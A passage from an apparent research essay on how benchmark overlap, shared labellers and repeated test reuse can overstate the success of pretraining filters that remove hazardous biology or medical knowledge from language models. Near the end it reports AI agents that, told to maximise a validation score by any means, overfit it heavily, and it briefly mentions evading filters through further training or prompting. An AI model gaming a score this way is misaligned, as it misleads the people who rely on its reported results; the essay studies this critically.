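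The overlap does not undermine the open-book result, because the answer is in the prompt and the test measures only whether the model can use it. It does weaken the closed-book result as independent evidence that the models lack hazardous knowledge. Although the questions are new and a different author wrote them, they are about the papers that supplied the filter's keywords and training examples, so the filter has the same advantage on them as on WMDP.

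O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on the forget papers and measured their WMDP scores again. The scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The overlap made this test harder for the filter to pass, because the forget papers closely match the questions.

In the 2026 version, O'Brien and colleagues compared training on the forget papers with further training on documents that the filter had removed, using the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous. For the same amount of text, the forget papers raised WMDP scores more, especially on the cloze test. They reasonably concluded that their original test had been demanding. The comparison also shows how specific the benchmark is, since even the documents rated most hazardous taught the model less of the material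 WMDP covers.

The forget corpus has a similar dual use outside data filtering. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used questions generated from the corpus to train models to refuse hazardous requests, then scored those models on WMDP's biology questions.

The benchmark's topics also shaped the test for unwanted damage. To check that the filtered models still knew ordinary biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap heavily with WMDP. They also excluded both subjects from their score for knowledge outside biology.

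This decision was defensible, because a drop in virology could be either unwanted damage or a sign that the filter was working. But it removed the independently written questions closest to the benchmark. The size of the drop on them would have suggested how far the filter's effect extended beyond WMDP's own questions, with a larger drop also suggesting some cost to harmless knowledge.

### The case for the design

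O'Brien and colleagues described defining which biological knowledge is dangerous as a separate problem, and wrote that they were "opting to simply use performance on the pre-existing WMDP-bio benchmark" as their target. They mainly wanted to know whether filtering can keep a chosen body of knowledge out of a model, and whether the knowledge then stays out. For that purpose, it makes sense for the filter and the test to share a target. The overlap becomes a problem when a reader takes the WMDP score as a measure of what a model knows about hazardous biology in general.

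In autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) worried, for reasons other than the overlap, that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of data filtering. He thought it should have put more emphasis on how attackers can get around a filter by training an open-weight model further or by giving it the missing information in a prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also took several precautions against overfitting. They kept all the rewritten versions of a paper in the same set as the original, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a document it had been trained on. They did little tuning of the classifier, accepting that more tuning might have improved the results. They replaced the documents the classifier removed from the annealing data with flagged documents that it had passed, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

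These steps make the filter less likely to have learned the peculiarities of individual papers. They don't address overfitting to the benchmark's topics, because the training, tuning and test papers all cover the same topics.

The breadth of the blocklist is a better defence against that. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms, which includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "vertebrate cells". Such terms appear in research on many subjects, hazardous or not. The filter removed similarly varied documents. A few that they picked at random include a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. Others were clearly removed by mistake, such as a news report on oil prices and an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

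The filter's breadth matters because the WMDP score misleads only if filtering leaves more knowledge of some topics than of others. A filter that removes a large share of all technical biology will remove much of the hazardous part too, whether or not WMDP tests it. Using the blocklist throughout training also lowered the average over four general benchmarks by only about half a point. O'Brien and colleagues came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

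However, the filter's breadth is uneven, because many of the sampled terms name viruses, parts of the immune system or materials for growing cells. It will remove many documents on a hazardous topic that shares this vocabulary, even if no WMDP question mentions the topic, and fewer on a hazardous topic with a different vocabulary. The basketball article is consistent with this, because the filter probably removed it for mentioning the pandemic.

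O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed as a precaution, so outsiders can't count them by topic. But they released the models, which other researchers can test with questions written independently of WMDP.

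## Labels and test texts produced by the filter's own source

A filter can overfit its test even if none of its keywords came from the benchmark. Developers often use the same labeller, whether a person or a program, to mark which training documents are hazardous and later to label or select the test documents. If the labeller doesn't recognise a certain kind of hazardous document, the filter never learns to remove that kind. The test doesn't record a miss either, because the labeller has marked those documents harmless or left them out.

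### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an invented example. Blood culture, the usual reference test for typhoid, finds only half of the infected patients but never gives a false positive. A new test finds 80% of them. If the two tests miss patients independently, researchers who treat blood culture as the truth will measure 80%. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test finds 96% of the infected patients that blood culture finds and 64% of the others, so the researchers measure 96% instead of the true 80%.

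For a hazard filter, let c be the share of hazardous documents that the labeller recognises. Let r₁ be the filter's recall on those documents and r₂ its recall on the ones the labeller misses. If the labeller raises no false alarms, then:

measured recall = r₁

true recall = c r₁ + (1 − c) r₂

overstatement = (1 − c)(r₁ − r₂)

Recall measured against the labeller's labels equals true recall if the labeller recognises every hazardous document, or if the filter catches the labeller's misses as often as it catches the rest. A filter that learned from the labeller will probably catch the misses less often. Suppose it catches 98% of the hazardous documents that the labeller recognises and 30% of the others. The developer measures 98% recall however many the labeller misses, but true recall is 91% if the labeller recognises nine in ten and 71% if it recognises six in ten.

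In the extreme case, the test under study forms part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this incorporation bias and warns that it makes a test look more accurate than it is.

Testing the trained model instead of the filter avoids the problem only if the test texts come from a source other than the labeller. If the labeller also picks the test texts, they will resemble the documents the filter removed, so the model will do badly on them regardless of what it learned from the documents the labeller missed.

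Random errors by the labeller do much less harm, because the documents it misses are like the ones it finds, and r₂ is close to r₁. But language models, which now do much of this labelling, make systematic errors. Hazardous documents are very rare in web text, and *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that a language model and the smaller classifier trained on its labels both did consistently worse on rare categories.

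### Checking one language model with another

A developer can ask a second language model to check the first one's labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a single model generated and screened all the examples, so the paper describes its accuracy figures as "agreement with that labeller". A model from another family agreed with 96.5% of the 1,065 test labels, which rules out a large number of careless errors but not mistakes that both models make.

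Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

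Polling many models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much a labeller's score can rise when another model supplies the reference labels. It used F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). Meta's Llama had an average F1 of 0.44 against labels from human annotators and 0.62 against labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the human labels, so the two models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with people. The task was subjective, and people might agree better with a model about virology papers.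 Even so, a developer with only GPT-4's labels would have considerably overestimated how well Llama matched the human annotators.

Related models can also distort the scoring of answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges usually favoured models trained on the judges' own output. The effect was large in comparisons involving Gemini 1.5 and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

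### Anthropic's synthetic test documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to test their filter, so they had a language model write some. They wanted to compare six ways of detecting hazardous text, which fall into five kinds:

| Kind of classifier | How it scores a document | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional | A model trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples rates the document | A small language model |
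| Prompted constitutional | A model reads Anthropic's written rules and flags violations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Two models predict the text, and the document counts as harmful if the one exposed to harmful documents predicts it much better | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | A simple program weighs the word pairs in the document | Far less computation than the small model |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely names from a list of hazards occur | The least computation of all |

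Chen and colleagues also tried a second set of rules for the prompted classifier. They exposed the holdout-loss model to harmful documents in two ways, either by training it further on them or by putting them in its prompt.

Chen and colleagues created the harmless test documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They created the harmful ones by having a "helpful-only" version of the same model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, answer questions from WMDP. The prompted constitutional classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues left the list of names out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only some hazards.

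The comparison has two kinds of overlap. WMDP supplied both the questions that the harmful documents answered and those later used to test the trained models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and ran the first classifier. The harmful and harmless documents may also have been unusually easy to tell apart, because they answered questions from two different exams and came from two versions of the model, which may have had different writing styles.

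WMDP mattered less here than it did for the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, because Anthropic defined the hazard with its own rules. At this stage the benchmark affected only the evidence about which classifier worked best.

That evidence turned out to be misleading. Since running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on everything was impractical, Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage after the fine-tuned classifier. Models trained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text. The fine-tuned classifier alone had removed about a third of the measured knowledge at its selected threshold. Adding the list of names to that classifier made no consistent difference.

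The slight rise could be noise, because the unfiltered model beat guessing by only 8.7 points, so an uncertainty of 0.4 points in accuracy is about 0.05 on the relative score. The lack of any reduction is harder to attribute to noise. If the second stage checked only the documents the first had flagged, as its computing needs suggest, it could only return documents to the training data. Each hazardous document it wrongly cleared would have weakened the filter.

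Chen and colleagues offered two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones, so a classifier that does well on one kind may do badly on the other. Labelled examples may also convey a subtle definition of harm better than a written prompt does.

The first explanation is plausible because the test documents were answers to exam questions, which are rare on the web. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that model-written text tends to be cleaner and more coherent than real text, which has typos and slang, and that classifiers trained on model-written text may perform poorly on real text. A classifier tested on clean text may likewise score higher than it would on real web pages.

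Real collections also contain a far smaller share of harmful documents than a typical test set. Suppose half the test documents were harmful and the classifier labeled 96% of each half correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.96. In a collection of a million documents with 1,000 harmful ones, the same classifier would flag 960 harmful documents and 39,960 harmless ones, for a precision of about 2%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran an existing safety classifier on real pretraining text and rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most severe category. Only 2.7% belonged there, and 61% were benign. The false alarms included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code, which someone writing a synthetic test set would be unlikely to think of including.

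Chen and colleagues did read samples of real documents that the filter had flagged, and found that these matched the hazards they wanted to remove. This was a useful check on precision but, as with the flagged web pages in *Deep Ignorance*, it couldn't show what the filter had missed.

The trained models' WMDP scores exposed the failure of the two-stage filter. The synthetic documents covered the same topics as WMDP, so the problem was probably the kind of text rather than the choice of topics. Neither test could have detected a failure on a hazardous topic that WMDP leaves out.

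### Medical text cleaned with the filter's labelling method

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to filter out medicine, their stand-in for a hazard, while preserving biology. They trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their main filter hid individual medical tokens and left the rest of each document in place.

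Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One Claude model described each feature in words, and another, Claude Sonnet 4, identified which descriptions were medical. After a quality check, 600 features remained. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The tokens next to it also counted if they activated at least one, so that the labels would cover whole phrases. Rathi and Radford then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to filter the pretraining text.

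One of the tests used text prepared with the same labelling method. It measured loss on PubMed articles. Loss is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Claude Sonnet 4 first removed articles that weren't medical, and the token-labelling method then removed the non-medical tokens from the rest.

If the method fails to recognise some medical wording, it leaves that wording in the training text and out of the medical test. Rathi and Radford used the same method to clean the biology test, so biology that the method mistakes for medicine is missing from both the training text and the test, which makes the damage to biology look smaller than it is.

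They acknowledged a related weakness. One version of the filter works by switching off training on medical tokens, which directly affects a model's loss on those tokens, so they described loss as a somewhat "privileged" measure. For a fairer assessment, they also gave their largest models medical exams and open-ended health questions that other people had written:

| Test | Source of the material | Effect of hiding medical tokens | Effect of removing whole documents |
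|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical articles | PubMed, cleaned with the filter's labelling method | Equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 7,000 times less computation | About 30 times less |
| MedMCQA and MedQA | Indian medical entrance exams and US licensing exams | Accuracy near chance | Accuracy near chance |
| HealthSearchQA | Health questions that people often search for | Answers correct about a tenth as often | A smaller drop |

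For HealthSearchQA, the main text gives a tenfold drop in correctness and a figure caption gives a drop of up to twentyfold.

These effects are on different scales, so nobody can say exactly how much the shared labelling method inflated the first one. For models trained this way, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The 7,000-fold figure therefore means that the largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million. With document filtering, a model of the same size was equivalent to an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

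Multiples of this kind are sensitive to small changes in loss. If the labelling method missed a tenth of the medical tokens in the test articles, and filtering did not affect the model's predictions of those tokens, including them would shrink the rise in loss by a tenth. The 7,000-fold figure could then drop to about 2,900, which would still be a very large effect.

The exams and health questions support the same conclusion. A model that had learned a lot of medicine from wording the filters didn't recognise should have been able to answer some of the exam questions, but the filtered models scored near chance. The exams can't confirm the huge gap between the two filters, because both brought scores on MedMCQA and MedQA close to chance, and scores can't fall much further. The health questions do show token filtering well ahead. Claude Sonnet 4 judged those answers and had also helped to label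 the training data, but it played no part in choosing the questions.

The exams are not fully independent of the filter, either. Rathi and Radford wrote that they based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in MedMCQA, MedQA and the medical part of MMLU. Their definition excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, and pregnancy and childcare, which many doctors would include. The exam scores are good evidence that the filter removed what the exams emphasise, but weaker evidence about the rest of medicine.

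In one experiment, they trained other token classifiers without the autoencoder, on labels that Claude Sonnet 4 had given to whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly less effective, so the original filter's success doesn't depend on peculiarities of the autoencoder's labels. It could still depend on what Claude Sonnet 4 classifies as medical, since that model had also chosen the autoencoder's medical features.

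Rathi and Radford also found that classifiers with higher F1 scores made better filters, contrary to Anthropic's experience. Each classifier hid 20% of tokens, so none had an advantage from filtering more. The results probably differ partly because Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on real pages from FineWeb-Edu, the collection they meant to filter, while Chen and colleagues used model-written answers. But Rathi and Radford's F1 scores and filtering results were partly bound to agree, because F1 measured how well a classifier matched the autoencoder's labels, and the same labelling method had shaped the text on which they measured the trained models' loss.

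### One classifier for the filter and the test

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) followed the same medical set-up with models of up to about a billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, then used some of them during pretraining to push the model away from predicting medical text. They listed the shared classifier as a limitation, warning that the test texts it selected "may share blind spots with training-data selection".

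Glarou and Jaggi got their labels from Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba. They had it label 50,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu five times each and kept the majority label. Repeated labelling by one model reduces its random errors but not its systematic ones. They also labelled 300 further documents by hand, and Qwen's F1 on these was 0.89. They then trained a simple classifier on Qwen's labels and removed the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of all tokens.

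This removed 99% of the documents that Qwen labelled medical. The hand-labelled sample allows a rough estimate of recall by human labels. If Qwen recognises 89% of medical documents, the filter's true recall is between 88% and 99%, depending on how many of the documents Qwen missed were removed anyway. Many of them probably were, because more than half of the removed documents weren't medical by Qwen's labels, and Qwen may well have mislabelled some of those.

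The same classifier divided the held-out web pages into a medical test and a general one. The medical test contains only pages with very high scores. At that threshold, the classifier finds 51% of the medical documents, so the test leaves out the half that are less obviously medical. The general test consists of pages that pass the filter, including any medical pages the classifier missed, and a model that predicts those pages well gets credit for preserving harmless knowledge.

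Most of the other tests used material that the classifier had no part in choosing. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on PubMed articles, on research abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, on philosophy papers, and on biology abstracts from bioRxiv, which they sorted by the subjects that the papers' authors had assigned. They also measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical exam questions and to 16,407 consumer health questions from a collection called MedQuAD. For their largest model, filtering alone changed the loss per token as follows, with higher numbers meaning worse predictions:

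| Test material | Who or what selected it | Change in loss from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | The filter's classifier | −0.02 |
| PubMed articles | The PubMed collection | +0.21 |
| Answers to medical questions | Exam writers and health websites | +1.27 |
| Answers to MMLU biology questions | Exam writers | +0.44 |
| Answers to other MMLU questions | Exam writers | +0.03 |

The outside tests resolve much of the concern about medicine. A rise of 1.27 means that the filtered model gave each token of the correct answers to medical questions a probability about 3.6 times lower on average, and the classifier played no part in choosing those questions. The rise on PubMed articles is much smaller, probably because most words in an article are ordinary ones that a model can predict without knowing medicine.

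They also reveal a drawback of filtering that the classifier's own test could not. The filtered model did clearly worse than the unfiltered one on biology questions, though it did slightly better on general web pages, as one would expect since it had trained on more of them.

The paper's main result is that a suppressed model needs over 20 times as much further medical training as one that was only filtered to regain the unfiltered model's performance. This result also comes from PubMed articles. The shared classifier could have affected it only indirectly, through the loss on general web pages that Glarou and Jaggi used to give the methods similar side effects.

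The outside tests still share a definition with the filter. Glarou and Jaggi took their description of medicine from Rathi and Radford, who had based it largely on three of the four sets of medical questions used here. MedQuAD and the PubMed articles played no part in that definition, so they are more independent evidence. Even these give only an average over many medical subjects, so the filter could have missed a few without much effect on the average. Glarou and Jaggi called their outside tests "complementary but not exhaustive" and left open how sensitive their results are to medical subfields the classifier overlooked.

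## Choosing filters and thresholds by their benchmark score

A developer can overfit a filter to a benchmark without taking any keywords, documents or labels from it. They can do so by training models with several filters, keeping the filter whose model scores lowest on the hazardous questions, and reporting that score. The chosen filter may have removed more hazardous knowledge than the others, but its model may also have scored low by chance, or the filter may happen to suit the benchmark's topics. The reported score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

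### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. For a hazard filter, the measure is the benchmark score and the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge.

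Regressional Goodhart requires only random error in the measurement. The candidate with the best measurement probably had a lucky error as well as a good true value, so the filter with the lowest WMDP score is probably a little worse than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A low WMDP score is good evidence of a general lack of knowledge only if nobody has altered the model with WMDP in mind. A developer who keeps tightening a filter until the score reaches 25% may still produce a model with plenty of biology knowledge outside the benchmark's six topics. The score also can't fall much below 25%, so at that point it no longer distinguishes a thorough filter from a narrow one.

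Causal Goodhart occurs when the developer's own action breaks the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. Training a model on a lot of technical biology raises its WMDP score and also teaches it hazardous material that WMDP doesn't test. Deleting only the papers behind the questions lowers the score but leaves most of the other material in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because they are more informative, but rewarding length alone produces longer answers that are no better.

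Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose aims differ from those of the party using the metric. If a regulator accepted a low WMDP score as proof of safety, a company that wanted to keep its model good at biology could choose a filter that removed just enough data to pass. The published filtering experiments show no sign of this.

Choosing by a flawed measure can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. A close match between a filter and the benchmark's topics can produce such differences, but noise on a long test rarely does. In the earlier worked example, a developer who chose by score would pick the uneven filter, even though it left more hazardous knowledge than the even one.

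### The best of several equally good filters

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer tests K filters, all of which lower the model's accuracy by the same true amount d. The measured reduction for filter i is

x_i = d + σ z_i

Here σ is the standard error of a measurement and z_i is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, independent for each filter. The developer keeps the filter with the largest measured reduction. Since d and σ are the same for every filter, the winner is simply the one with the largest z. Its expected measured reduction is

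E[max x_i] = d + σ m_K

where m_K is the expected value of the largest of K standard normal draws. The selection effect, the average amount by which the reported reduction exceeds the true one, is σ m_K.

With two filters, m_K is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56. This is because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, and two standard normal draws have an expected average of zero and an expected distance of 2/√π. For larger K, m_K rises slowly and stays below √(2 ln K). It is 1.54 for ten filters and 2.51 for a hundred, so this tenfold increase in filters raises the overstatement by less than two thirds.

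A developer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with artificial agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to correct, because Bayesian statistics offers a method. The developer moves each filter's result towards the average of all the candidates, and moves it further when the noise is larger. If the filters' true effects vary about as much as the noise does, the best estimate for each filter is halfway between its own result and the average. This correction requires the results for every filter the developer tried, including the rejected ones.

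### Anthropic's published figures

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of their filter at a range of thresholds, kept the best version and reported its result at a threshold of 0.939. This was the 2.9-point drop described earlier, from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, which is 33% of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over guessing. They used WMDP questions both to choose the filter and to report its effect.

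They didn't publish the number of thresholds they tried. The table shows how the answer would change the result if all the candidates were equally good and 0.4 points were the standard error of each score:

| Candidates (assumed) | Expected largest draw, m_K | Overstatement, in points | Reduction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 26% |
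| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 22% |

With ten candidates, about a fifth of the reported drop would be due to chance. The filter would still have removed about a quarter of the measured knowledge, so the selection effect alone can't explain the drop.

Several assumptions probably make the estimate of the overstatement too large. The candidates were not equally good, since adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second stage made the filter clearly worse. A candidate well behind the leader has little chance of winning by luck. If the true effects of two filters differ by a full point, the expected overstatement is about 0.05 points, compared with 0.23 if they are equal.

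Chen and colleagues compared the three versions on how much harmless chemistry and biology the model kept, as well as on WMDP. They chose a threshold at which none of the tests of harmless knowledge showed a significant drop, so they could have rejected a version that scored well on WMDP only by chance.

The errors may not be independent either, because every model answered the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, it was easy for all of them. An error that all the candidates share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, the selection effect becomes σ√(1 − ρ) m_K. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the ten-candidate figure to about 0.3 points.

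The blog post doesn't define "± 0.4". If it is a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is only about 0.2 and every overstatement in the table halves. But a single model that answers 31% of WMDP's 3,668 questions correctly has a standard error of about 0.76 points from the limited number of questions alone. Since 0.4 is smaller than that, it may measure something narrower, such as variation between repeated runs, in which case the total noise was larger than the table assumes.

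### Noise and fit to the benchmark's topics

Using four times as many questions of the same kind would halve the part of the noise that comes from the questions. A developer could also choose a filter using half of the questions and report its score on the other half, so that luck on the first half doesn't inflate the result.

Luck in training is harder to remove. Two models trained on the same filtered text will score differently if their weights start from different random values. A filter may win because its model happened to learn less than usual. That model will also score low on fresh questions, so the developer has to train another model with the same filter to find out what the filter usually achieves. This matters most if the developer tests filters on small models and then uses the winner on a large one.

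A filter can score well because it suits the benchmark's topics, and neither fresh questions on those topics nor retraining will reveal this. Suppose ten filters differ in how much hazardous knowledge they remove overall and, independently, in how well they match the test's topics. Each difference changes their benchmark scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test is so long that noise is negligible. The combined standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41 points. The best of ten filters scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2.2 points here. Half of that lead comes from matching the topics. That half would reappear on any new set of questions written to the same plan, but would disappear on hazardous topics that the plan leaves out.

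Choosing by score in this example favoured the filters that fit the benchmark, even though the developer did nothing improper and may never have looked at a question. The chosen filter is still better than average at removing hazardous knowledge in general, so the choice was worth making, but the score makes its advantage look twice as large as it is.

### The theory of reusing a test

The selection formula applies when the developer has listed all the candidates in advance, which statisticians can allow for fairly easily. For ten listed models and a test with 3,668 questions, the standard formula gives 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within 2.9 points of its true value. For a thousand models, the margin is only 3.8 points.

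Developers often look at a filter's score, change the keywords or the threshold, and test again. Each filter then depends on the results of the previous ones, so the guarantee for a fixed list no longer applies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. An analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, then uses the same data to fit a model with those variables. The model shows significant relationships even if none of the variables is related to the outcome.

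The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Dwork and colleagues designed a less restrictive alternative called the reusable holdout. The analyst works freely with a training set but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm. For each candidate, the algorithm compares its average result on the training set with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the algorithm returns an average with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. The analyst learns so little about the held-out data that overfitting to it becomes very difficult.

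This method permits a number of checks that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of checks that detect overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. A filter developer could adapt it by tuning on one half of the WMDP questions and having a program control access to the other half. The guarantee would cover only questions like those in the second half, so it would not protect against a filter that overfits to the benchmark's topics.

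Such guarantees are also loose for a test as short as WMDP. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analysed a stricter method that tells the developer only whether each new model beats the best so far. With up to 50 trials and 5,000 test examples, it guarantees the first recorded score to within 2.4 points and the score at the seventh improvement to within 4.7. For WMDP's 3,668 questions, their formula gives 2.8 and 5.5 points. After several improvements, the guarantee is too wide to confirm a drop of 2.9 points, though the actual error would probably be much smaller.

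### How much overfitting reuse has caused

Machine learning researchers have reused the same public tests for years, usually with no such protection, and this has done less damage than the theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of two widely used image recognition tests, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test.

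The pattern across models suggests that overfitting didn't cause those drops. Tuning models to the old images would have made the later models' gains smaller on the new ones, but each extra point of accuracy on the old tests came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They assembled three new ImageNet tests of correctly labelled images from the same pool, and average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how strongly human labellers had to agree before an image was included.

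They couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated all the scores by a similar amount. This would leave the ranking intact, which is enough for choosing between image classifiers. The inflation would matter more for a hazard filter, because a claim that a model is safe depends on how much the model knows, not on how the filter ranks against others.

The online competition platform Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores during the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions. Any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than 1 point, even with up to 35,000 submissions to a competition. Most of the exceptions had tests that were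 very small or not split at random, including one with 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting. WMDP has 3,668, and the robust version of its biology test has 868.

One of the Kaggle competitions, on speech recognition, had a public test about as small as WMDP, with 3,171 examples. Contestants made 24,263 submissions, and the public scores of the top tenth still didn't overstate their private scores overall. A small test therefore doesn't always lead to serious overfitting, even after many more trials than any filter developer could run.

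#### Newer evidence, including language models

To measure the effect of reusing a test set, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and used the test set to choose among 30 combinations of training settings at a time. This inflated average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, partly because choosing with a separate validation set often led to the same settings. The inflation was 1.0 to 1.6 points on a language task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 4,000 examples in total. The ranking of the models barely changed on any task. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also found no such overfitting in about 60% of searches for good training settings.

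The language task resembles filtering more closely, because its data are limited and its results are noisy. An inflation of 1.0 to 1.6 points would be a large part of the 2.9-point drop that Anthropic reported, but a much smaller part of the nearly 9-point drop on the robust questions in *Deep Ignorance*.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same problem in choosing prompts. They tuned prompts for eleven language models and tested them on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the results averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of this gap comes from the reference averaging over several prompts instead of using only the best one, rather than from luck. To avoid the problem, they repeatedly split the questions at random, weighted the prompts by their scores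 on one part and measured the result on the other.

The kind of access a developer has to the test seems to matter more than the number of trials. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents improve models for eight tasks and measured their progress on a validation set. When the agents received only feedback on their scores, they overfitted very little. In the five classification tasks, with the stricter form of feedback, the validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some of these tasks also used smaller or noisier data. In 38 of 102 recorded results, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

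A developer who compares a few thresholds by their WMDP scores is in much the same position as the agents with limited feedback. Someone who reads the questions and writes keywords to match them has the kind of access that led to severe overfitting. A developer who builds a blocklist from the forget corpus is between the two, because they see the papers behind the questions but not the questions.

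*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports two less reassuring results. Recent language models did much worse on familiar benchmark tasks after small changes to the requirements or the starting code, and some models reproduced complete test questions and answers from memory. Kaggle withholds its test answers, so contestants couldn't train on them. The Kaggle results may therefore be too optimistic a guide to language models.

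In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed that reusing a benchmark becomes riskier when developers judge models on several criteria at once. A developer using one criterion learns about the test only when a model sets a new record, but with several criteria, many more models can be the best at some combination of them, and the developer learns a little more from each. In simulated attacks on language model benchmarks, feedback on several criteria led to gaps of about 8 points between reused and held-out scores near the top of the range, compared with 4 points for feedback on a single overall score.

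Filter developers use several criteria because they want to remove hazardous knowledge and preserve everything else. Chen and colleagues, for example, used WMDP and five tests of harmless abilities. However, the simulated attackers were trying to exploit the test and made between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi left open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Which case filtering resembles

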